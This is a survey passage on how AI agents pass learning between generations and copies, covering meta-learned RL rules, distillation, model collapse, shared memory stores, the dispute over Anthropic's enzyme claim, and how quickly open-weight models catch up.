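An agent might play a game with two levers, where one gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives nothing. The rewarding lever changes from task to task, and the agent gets four pulls per task. An agent that always pulls the same lever averages a reward of 2 per task. An agent that switches after an unrewarded pull averages 3.5, because only its first pull is a guess. Training on many such tasks can store this strategy in the weights, while the internal state records which lever gave the reward this time. A new agent with the same weights and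 a blank internal state inherits the strategy but has to find the rewarding lever for itself.

At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered a learning rule that, unlike a strategy stored in one network, can update the weights of agents of different sizes. People wrote rules such as PPO as formulas, but in the new system, DiscoRL, a separate "meta-network" takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and outputs the loss that the agent trains on.

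The meta-network starts out random, so its learning rule is useless at first. Hundreds of agents learn by this rule in parallel, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they do and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. The agents also output extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, and the meta-network learns to use them. These predictions turned out to carry information about large future rewards and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

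Disco57, a rule discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked on two other collections of games with very different observations and actions. Adding those collections to the discovery process produced a second rule, Disco103. Oh and colleagues tested both rules on three more games and found performance improved with the number and variety of environments used for discovery. The rules outperformed many existing algorithms and could train agents with far more weights than those in the original population.

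An agent that inherits such a rule benefits from the lifetimes of many earlier agents but knows nothing about any game they played. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, still called it an open question whether a program could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value estimates. It is less clear which method of discovery is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, report a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

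### Starting from an earlier agent

Copying an earlier agent's weights passes on its skills immediately, along with its habits. A developer who wants a different architecture, or wants to avoid those habits, can start with new weights and use the earlier agent as a teacher. Kickstarting, which Simon Schmitt and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the new agent both to earn rewards and to match the old agent's outputs. Adam Stooke and colleagues repeated this kind of teaching over several generations of agents in XLand, a large collection of simulated games. Cook and colleagues cite the XLand work as finding that training in generations helps agents get past strategies that work well enough to keep them from finding better ones.

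*Time Without Death* (Canhui Liu, 2026) uses a simulation to compare copying skills with writing them down. When agents die and their successors receive a copy of their skill, individual ability reaches about 93%. But complete beginners given only the shared written record score 50%, no better than chance, because nobody has written anything useful. When skills die with their owners and only the record survives, beginners who read it reach 93%. The rules largely build in this result, since agents that copy skills never write. When Liu instead let selection decide whether agents should take on the burden of writing, the habit rarely spread. Still, the simulation illustrates a weakness of copied weights, which a newcomer with a different network can't use directly.

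Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, pass learning to new networks through a few invented training examples. Each example pairs an artificial observation, which need not resemble a real one, with a score for every action. To create the examples, a program trains a new random network on them for one gradient step and lets it play. It then calculates how to change the examples so that the network would have scored higher, and repeats the process with another random network.

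Two examples were enough for the simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They teach the agent to push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning. The Atari game *Centipede* required ten examples. After one gradient step on those ten, new agents averaged 8,042 points, compared with 8,011 for agents trained on the game itself.

Creating the ten examples took 8 hours and 17 minutes, while training one agent in the ordinary way took 54 minutes. Once the examples existed, training each new agent on them took only 0.18 seconds, so they saved time for anyone who wanted ten or more agents. But the program used 64 million data points to create them, eight times as many as one ordinary training run.

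The full method worked for only one of four Atari games, *Centipede*. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the new agents scored 415 points, compared with 4,310 for ordinary training, and the researchers ran out of computing power before the process finished. The examples also work better for some networks than for others. On the pole task, networks with different numbers of layers still scored the full 500 points, but networks whose random starting weights came from a different distribution averaged between 175 and 258.

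### Watching a predecessor

Cook and colleagues gave new agents no weights, outputs or advice from their predecessors, but let each one see its predecessor acting in the same environment. A new agent receives only its own rewards, with none for imitation, so it has to learn for itself whether its predecessor is worth following.

Their criterion for success compares several short lives with one long one. Let $R_T(\pi_G)$ be the score of an agent from generation $G$ after $T$ steps of its own experience. Accumulation succeeds if

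$$R_T(\pi_G)>R_{G\cdot T}(\pi_1),$$

where the right side is the score of an agent that learned alone for $G$ times as long. With five generations of 100,000 steps each, the last generation has to beat an agent that had 500,000 steps to itself. Without this condition, later generations could look better simply because more training had taken place.

The newcomer sees less and less of its predecessor as it learns. In the version where learning happens in context, each lifetime consists of $K$ trials with fixed weights. Counting trials from $k=0$, the predecessor is visible at each step with probability

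$$p=1-\frac{k}{K-1}.$$

With four trials, the probabilities are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. In the last trial, the agent has to act alone, and the next generation watches it repeat that trial. In the version where learning happens in weights, the probability falls steadily from 100% to 0% over the training run.

The in-context agents first had to learn how to learn from others. To teach them this, Cook and colleagues extended RL² by adding a demonstrator that could see the full state of the environment but sometimes made mistakes. The demonstrator was present only during this training phase.

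In one of the tasks, Memory Sequence, an agent must work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Agents that learned in context over several generations outperformed both RL² agents with one long lifetime and the imperfect demonstrators from their own training.

If those demonstrators were too accurate, agents relied on copying them and did not learn to explore for themselves, so later generations had little to add. If the demonstrators were too random, agents did not learn to use them at all. In Goal Sequence, where an agent must visit goals in the right order on a small grid, the best demonstrators were more accurate but still imperfect. Scores there typically dropped a little in the last trial or two, when agents acted mostly or entirely alone.

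In the weights version of Memory Sequence, agents after one generation of accumulation outperformed agents trained in a single run as long as five generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to form early habits that later training does not undo. Each generation starts from random weights, so it can keep what is useful in its predecessor's behaviour without inheriting the weights that encode those habits.

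To test this, the researchers reset the last two layers of the network during training. The resets also helped agents that learned alone, so some of the benefit of a new generation comes from resetting the network. Combining resets with accumulation worked better than either by itself.

On Goal Sequence, agents that accumulated learning in their weights across generations outperformed a single training run as long as four generations combined. In a route-planning task with 24 cities, agents needed two generations to outperform a single run as long as five generations combined, and later generations improved little.

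The criterion somewhat understates the experience available to a newcomer because it counts steps along only one line of descent. Each generation in the weights version of Memory Sequence had five agents, and newcomers could watch all five predecessors. The environments were also tiny. Goal Sequence used a seven-by-seven grid, and every generation of the weights version of Memory Sequence learned the same fixed sequence. The experiments show that accumulation can emerge from agents pursuing only their own rewards, but agents in more open-ended settings would have to pass on much more than a sequence of digits.

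### Accumulation with language models

Later experiments use richer games and agents that communicate in words. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a video game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. Over ten generations, scores rose in all eight games that the first generation had not already mastered. In two of these games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. A message could describe only one of several good strategies, which discouraged successors from trying the others.

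How much agents can communicate affects how much knowledge they accumulate. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models this mathematically and finds a smooth but non-linear relationship between each learner's capacity to communicate and the performance of populations over generations. It also matters whether what agents pass on lasts. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, long chains of improvement appeared only when agents reused and extended lasting artifacts, and the chains stayed short when agents could pass things on only through messages.

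A harder test is whether agents that learn from one another outperform independent agents using the same resources. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave ten agents 100 rounds to choose among 25 options with unknown average rewards. Before each choice, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its reward. A simple hand-written program earned about 26 points more per agent with this information than without peers. Three language models did not gain reliably, and their reward per token fell by 30% to 52%, although only the largest drop was statistically significant.

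The models failed even though they copied well. In 93% of comparable cases where GPT-OSS-20B copied a peer, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found alone. But once agents could see good options, they stopped trying others, and the population made fewer discoveries. Some agents also used so many tokens deciding whom to copy that they had none left to make a choice.

Jha and colleagues then let agents write and revise their own skill files, which contain instructions for solving tasks. Access to peers helped one model find useful skills sooner and let another learn with a third fewer tokens, but neither model clearly outperformed independent learners at equal cost. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the first revisions, despite repeated copying and revision. This resembles the problem with over-accurate demonstrators, because agents have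 less incentive to explore when they have a good source to copy.

Training can teach a group of agents to use its members' knowledge better. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) studied groups of four agents in which each held some facts that the others lacked. It compared each group with as many independent agents as could run on the same budget, counting a task as solved if any one of the independent agents solved it. The untrained group scored 15 points below the independent agents, the first trained generation scored 6 points above them, and the fifth scored 23 points above them. Meanwhile, the budget the group used fell from the equivalent of 13.9 independent agents to 7.9. The 200 test tasks were also used to select the models during training, so the groups' scores are optimistic.

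### Model collapse

Language models also learn from earlier generations unintentionally, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, and models write a growing share of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs. They described a process they named model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and eventually produce outputs that barely resemble the original data.

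Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 bug reports describes an error hidden behind a success code, as in the payment case. Even a model that learned these proportions perfectly would omit this case from 1,000 new reports 37% of the time, and a successor trained only on those reports could not recover it. After ten generations, the chance that the case has vanished rises to 84%. If the process continues indefinitely, only one kind of report survives, and the chance that it is this one is 1 in 1,000.

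Real models add other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best weights. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect with OPT-125m, a small language model. Training on real encyclopedia text lowered its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34. Each later generation trained on text generated by the one before. When none of the original text was kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, but the models still did better than OPT-125m had before this training. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

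The outputs became more typical on average, but later generations also produced some text that the original model would never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with dubious claims about church architecture, and by the fifth generation the text was about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the benefit of keeping the original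 data did not depend on people having written it.

A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Suppose that fitting a line to one dataset gives an average squared error of $c$, and that each generation fits a line to noisy data generated from the previous line. If new data replace old data, each generation adds another $c$, so the error after $n$ generations is $nc$. If the data accumulate, generation $i$'s new data make up only $1/i$ of the total. Their noise moves the line $1/i$ as far, which adds $c/i^2$ to the squared error. The total can therefore never exceed

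$$c\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}c\approx1.64c.$$

More data accounts for only part of the benefit. If generation $i$ trains on $i$ times as much text, all of it from the latest model, it adds $c/i$ to the error, and the total keeps growing slowly. The table gives the error in this mathematical model as a multiple of $c$.

| Data for each new generation | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
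|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, fixed amount | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest outputs only, growing amount | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The language models behaved similarly. Without the original text they still got worse, but more slowly when the amount of synthetic text grew. Accumulation did not fully prevent image models from getting worse. The loss of face-generating models still rose slowly, and details such as glasses tended to disappear.

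Whether such results count as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead defines collapse as a model doing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data.

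Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers delete all their old data after each generation. But they take the forgetting of rare cases seriously. It can barely show in the average loss, because a model that forgets one bug report in a thousand may do just as well on the other 999.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that keeping old data prevents collapse but cannot improve performance from one generation to the next. Performance improves only if something new enters the loop, such as fresh real data or a check on the model's outputs.

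*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that, in experiments with medical images, mixing in real images slowed the decline across generations, while generating more synthetic ones did not prevent it. Filtering out poor synthetic images improved the results further, even when only 25% of the images were real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping the process stable.

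A model can learn from its own outputs when they are verified, because verification adds information the model lacked. Similarly, a student can surpass its teacher by training only on the teacher's correct answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data worked much better than unverified data and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data.

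The choice of starting weights also matters. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains every new model from the same base on all the verified data so far, instead of continuing from the previous model. An error in one generation's weights can then reach the next only through the data, where a verifier may catch it. But a verifier can only accept or reject what a model produces, so if the models have stopped writing patches for errors hidden behind a success code, filtering can't restore those patches.

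## Can deployed agents share lessons without retraining?

Copies of a deployed language model usually don't learn from one another, because their weights stay fixed and each copy works in a private context. Keeping contexts private makes sense because they may contain a company's code or its customers' orders. But if a thousand copies run into the same payment fault in one week, each may spend an hour on it.

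Developers can share lessons between agents as text, without changing the weights. An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that improved with experience while its weights stayed fixed. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation where agents do things like growing a plant, CLIN scored 23 points higher after repeated tries at the same task than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its own written reflections. Memories from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points, and updating the memories during those tasks added another 7.

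### From one agent's attempt to another's context

Suppose the first agent in the payment case belongs to a system that shares lessons. The system starts by recording the agent's attempt. A record of one hour can contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of them useless to other agents.

A language model then reads the record and extracts a lesson, such as "This service sometimes returns code 200 with an error in the body, so check the body." It can also save a reusable program, in this case a short function that returns any error message in a reply. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft and kept a library of programs that had worked. New programs could call older ones, so the agent could build on its earlier skills.

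Next, the system stores the lesson with a description of when it applies. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) write each memory as a pair $(k, v)$, where the key $k$ is what the system searches and the value $v$ is what the agent reads. Many systems search by meaning. A network converts each key into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system retrieves the memories whose lists are closest to the new task's list.

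A lesson helps only if an agent can find it, which depends partly on the key it is filed under. The second agent is told that payments are missing, so its search may miss a lesson filed under "status code 200" but find the same lesson filed under "payments missing from the records". Searching again during the task could also turn up the lesson filed under "status code 200", because by then the agent may have seen a suspicious reply with that code.

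Finally, the system adds the lesson to the second agent's context. The agent reads it like any other text and can go straight to the cause.

Mozilla.ai's *cq* implements this loop for coding agents. It stores lessons on the user's own computer, lets teams share them internally, and provides a screen where people can review them. A later release, *cq exchange*, adds private areas and a public store open to agents elsewhere.

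### Raw records or written lessons?

Extracting a lesson throws away detail that another agent might have needed. Hu and colleagues tested whether keeping the raw record works better. Their agent worked through 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of a harder kind, saving its experience as it went. A comparison agent did only the harder tasks.

In ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, the first kind of task was to put an object somewhere, and the second was to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the first kind mixed several instructions, such as opening a door, and the second was always to find an object. The table shows success on unseen tasks of the harder kind.

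| Memory | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 49% |
| Raw records, harder kind only | 80.5% | 53.5% |
| Raw records, both kinds | 71.0% | 46.0% |
| Written lessons, harder kind only | 65.5% | 46.0% |
| Written lessons, both kinds | 72.0% | 55.0% |

Raw records worked better when all the experience came from the same kind of task. Adding experience from the easier kind of task made the records less useful but made written lessons more useful. A record of putting a mug on a shelf has no cleaning step, so an agent that follows it closely will fail at the harder task, which requires one. A lesson such as "search the most likely places first" applies to both tasks.

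In ALFWorld, raw records hurt performance mainly on the hardest tasks. Adding records of easier tasks lowered success by 26 points on tasks the agent could not solve without memory, but raised it by about 5 points on tasks it could already solve.

Hu and colleagues conclude that written lessons are safer to reuse. The direction of the change supports this, but with both kinds of experience in memory, the two formats did about equally well in ALFWorld, and both did far better than no memory. Their measure of transfer can also make a weak system look good. In BabyAI, storing each lesson separately instead of in bundles gave the largest gain from earlier experience, but that 15-point gain only raised success from 32% to 47%, below the 49% the agent achieved with no memory.

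### When a lesson is wrong or out of date

A wrong lesson can look right for a long time. Suppose the first agent slowed down the requests and added a check of the body before its tests passed. The model that reads the record attributes the success to the slower requests and writes, "If payments go missing, slow the requests down." The second agent follows this advice, and its tests pass because the errors occur only when requests come too fast. The store now contains two successes for the lesson, but neither agent has learned that the program misses errors, and payments will disappear again on the next busy day.

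Running the tests with each change alone would have exposed the mistake. In the code-repair experiments of *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a system accepts a new skill only if results from running code support it. Even accepted skills could do harm when retrieved for the wrong tasks. The researchers kept the proposed skills and acceptance decisions the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve the skills. That change determined whether a skill useful for one family of faults improved or harmed overall performance. Their solution is to retrieve skills only for the family they came from. The payment lesson, for instance, could waste the time of agents working with services that report every error in the status code.

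Lessons can also deteriorate as a model edits them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares memories that a model writes from all recorded attempts at once with memories that it keeps revising as new batches of attempts arrive. In the payment case, a few rounds of editing could turn "this service reports some errors with code 200" into "code 200 means an error", which would be wrong almost everywhere.

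Other lessons start out right and become wrong later. Suppose the saved function looks for a field named "error", and the payment service renames that field "problem". The function now finds nothing in any reply, so an agent that trusts it will rule out the true cause and may take longer than an agent with no memory. Storing the service's version and the date with each lesson helps, as does a quick test of the function on a reply known to contain an error.

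### A store shared by different systems

*EpiCon* (2026) tests whether different agent systems can use and add to one store, which it calls a bank. The systems differ in their harness, the program that runs a model as an agent and manages its tools and context. The two harnesses are OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek-Harness. The models' weights stay fixed.

The lessons contain images as well as text, because the tasks involve documents, charts, maps and diagrams. Two small models, each with 2 billion weights, manage the bank. One revises the lesson for a question over repeated attempts and decides when to include images. The other sorts lessons into a tree, merges related ones and retrieves them for new questions. When Codex had no bank and up to five attempts at each question, adding images to its text notes raised its score on a visual mathematics test from 27.2 to 40.6.

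Each system built a bank of lessons from 1,000 practice questions, then made one attempt at each of 4,538 other questions from eleven benchmarks. The bank raised the average score by 1.7 to 4.9 points over no memory, depending on the combination of harness and model. Sorting the lessons into a tree worked better than keeping them in a flat list on all four benchmarks used to compare the two. On one test of reading documents, the tree scored 67.3 and the flat list 52.2.

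A bank also helped systems that had not built it. The researchers gave a bank that Codex had built with the model Qwen3.8-27B to two other systems. Codex running a different model, Gemma4-31B, gained 3.2 points, and DeepSeek-Harness running Qwen3.8-27B gained 4.2. DeepSeek-Harness averaged 54.6 with Codex's bank and 53.4 with its own bank in another experiment, though the two experiments used slightly different questions.

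In the most ambitious test, one harness built a bank, the other added to it using 1,000 new questions, and the first then used the expanded bank. Codex gained 2.1 points from the additions, and DeepSeek-Harness gained 3.2. Three fifths of Codex's gain came from a single benchmark of questions about multi-page documents. On another document benchmark, Codex's score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek-Harness, the weaker harness, added to the bank, while DeepSeek-Harness gained 13.6 points from Codex's additions.

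It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from having a second system, because the expanded banks drew on twice as many questions as the originals. The paper does not report a test in which the first harness worked through the extra 1,000 questions itself. The results do show that one system can use another's lessons, which is enough to make a shared store worthwhile when experience is difficult to collect.

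### Do agents keep improving?

*EpiCon* stops adding to its bank before the final test, but a deployed agent has to learn while it works. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this with sequences of related tasks in six areas, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. The fewer exploratory queries it makes, the higher it scores. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer queries for later questions.

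A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the benchmark runs every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each task. If the average scores are $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$, and the highest possible score is $r_{\max}$, the gain is

$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 when starting fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system's gain was about that large. The table compares several ways of keeping experience. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task.

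| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than using dedicated memory tools. Most of the results support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history. Keeping everything is possible only because each sequence has tens of tasks. A store that serves thousands of agents can't fit all their histories into one context, so it has to select what to include, and the tools lost information at that step.

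Halfway through the database sequence, the table names and some column formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. This makes the problem of the outdated payment lesson measurable. Across the benchmark, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

The benchmark also scores agents on the first task after each change, to measure how well they keep old lessons, and on later tasks, to measure how well they pick up new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying lessons across a change but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4, when given its full history, carried over almost nothing, so nearly all its gain came from repeated experience of the same conditions. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

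Agents can carry lessons from one task to the next only if the tasks have something in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee any reuse. On the sequences built for reuse, some memory designs clearly helped agents learn more than others did, but on the ordinary sequences there was little difference between them. On ordinary sequences and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse.

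*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also orders its tasks for reuse, with 100 in each of five areas, and lets agents create and edit skills after each task. Agents usually did better working through the tasks in order than doing each one independently, but the size of the gain varied substantially between models and areas. So a developer can't assume that adding a memory will help, and has to compare results with and without it on the work the agent will do.

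All three benchmarks give agents their own past experience. Sharing adds the problem that the agent reading the experience may work differently from the one that wrote it, which probably explains part of Codex's loss in *EpiCon*.

### Notes compared with retraining

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from office work, distinguishes retraining an agent from changing its harness, which includes any stored notes.

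Notes are much faster than retraining. The second agent can use the payment lesson seconds after the first agent saves it. Cursor's five-hour cycle is very quick for retraining, and it depends on many users supplying feedback on one kind of work. Retraining makes little sense for a lesson that only a few agents need this afternoon.

Weights can hold more lessons than an agent can read at once, and the agent doesn't have to look them up. A store may contain millions of notes, but an agent can use only the few that it retrieves and has room to read, and it has to reread them in every session. Training can also teach habits that are hard to put into words. If a developer expects agents to need a lesson millions of times, training it in once may be cheaper than having them read it each time.

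But training can erase what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The one-weight network from the gradient-averaging example is an extreme case. Trained on copy A's example alone, it reaches $w = 3$ and fits that example exactly. If it then trains only on copy B's example, it moves to $w = 1$, and its error on A's example is as large as it was at the start. Large networks have more room to keep both lessons, but they forget too, as Qwen3-8B did when Thinking Machines trained it on a company's documents. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces forgetting, if the developer still has them.

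An agent that saves new notes keeps its old ones, but it can still behave as if it had forgotten them. When Hu and colleagues gave their agent the harder ALFWorld tasks first and the easier ones second, its success at the harder tasks fell by 5.5 points when it saved raw records and by 3.5 when it saved written lessons. The old memories were still stored, but newer ones competed with them for space in the context. The test had only about a hundred tasks, so these figures are rough. This kind of forgetting is easier to repair because better retrieval can bring the old memories back.

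People can also read notes. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a wiki-style memory, based on a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An index helps agents and people find pages, and a log lists every addition in order. If agents start slowing their requests for no good reason, an engineer can search the wiki for the lesson responsible, see when it was added and delete it. Any lessons that a program has merged with the bad one also need correcting, so the wiki has to record where each lesson came from. Nobody can search a network's weights this way. To remove a lesson reliably, a developer generally has to return to a checkpoint from before the lesson and retrain without it.

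The privacy comparison between shared notes and training is less one-sided. A company can review a note and remove customers' names before sharing it, whereas training on whole sessions takes in everything they contain. But everyone who retrieves a shared note sees its exact words. A model trained on a private document may or may not repeat parts of it to a stranger, and its owner has no easy way to find out whether it will.

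Cursor openly retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Anthropic, however, said in September 2026 that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, after a biologist asked whether his team's unpublished work had reached other copies of the model.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, named ART, includes a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Its layout resembles part of CRISPR, a natural system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and no experiment has shown that it can edit anything.

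Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work, according to a New York Times story republished as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre also told the newspaper his team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, had known about the repeats for more than a year, and had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions of the model.

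Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

CNN covered the dispute in October in Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN "It is essentially the same finding", but did not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Its technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which the authors directed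 the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

Using the same model does not by itself connect the two groups. The text that Mestre's team typed was in the context of its own sessions, which the 950 agents could not read. For the drafts to reach those agents, Anthropic would have had to train on them, put them into a memory the agents shared, or let someone who had read them guide the search. Anthropic's statement denies training on the drafts and says its biologists could not see transcripts, and no public evidence suggests that any of the three happened.

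Independent discovery is also quite possible. The repeats are visible in the DNA sequences the agents were searching, and the agents started with more than 200,000 enzymes of the relevant type. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems.

Anthropic could test for traces of the drafts in Claude's weights. Mestre's team privately called the enzymes "jumbotrons". If Claude connected that name with the enzymes unprompted, or assigned much higher probability to sentences from the drafts than to close paraphrases, that would suggest it had been trained on the drafts. A negative result would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model can learn a fact without retaining the wording. Recul notes that outsiders also can't compare the two findings yet, because Mestre's work is unpublished.

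## How do capabilities spread between developers?

A company that runs its own language model can upgrade every copy at once by replacing the weights on its servers, as Cursor does up to several times a day, but this doesn't change a competitor's model. A capability spreads to the competitor only if the developer releases the weights, sells the model's outputs, publishes the method, shares the training environments or loses staff. Each route also requires the competitor to contribute something of its own.

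### What the receiver has to supply

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it themselves, but they still need tools to put around it and hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so running the model requires at least six of Nvidia's B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. Six chips cost about $43 an hour to rent at the late-November price in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), though they can serve many users at once.

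Buying a model's outputs through its interface transfers less. The receiver needs its own base model, good questions to ask, and the computing power to train on the answers. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. But to get a model that reasons well in many settings, the receiver probably still has to build training environments and do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

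A published method comes without trained weights, and often without the details that made it work. A developer who wants to use it has to supply the data, experiments and a full training run. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and that the leading companies would keep improving in the meantime. Those with more resources can also use methods published by competitors with less, such as DeepSeek's GRPO.

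A shared training environment consists of tasks and a program that scores attempts at them. The company Prime Intellect runs a public hub for such environments. A developer who uses one has to supply a model that already succeeds some of the time and the compute for its attempts.

Staff who change employers can bring unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed, but they still need chips at their new company. Hiring doesn't clearly favour the companies that are behind. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

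### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

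Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi probably counts as having caught up under this method. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. It took 8.5 months for reasoning (from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1) and 4.8 months for agents (from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6). They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period, but two or three data points are too few to establish a trend. Open models also took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and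 by that measure the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

The table adds estimates from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Skill tested | Source | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 |
| General ability | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Working as an agent | Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 |
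| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |

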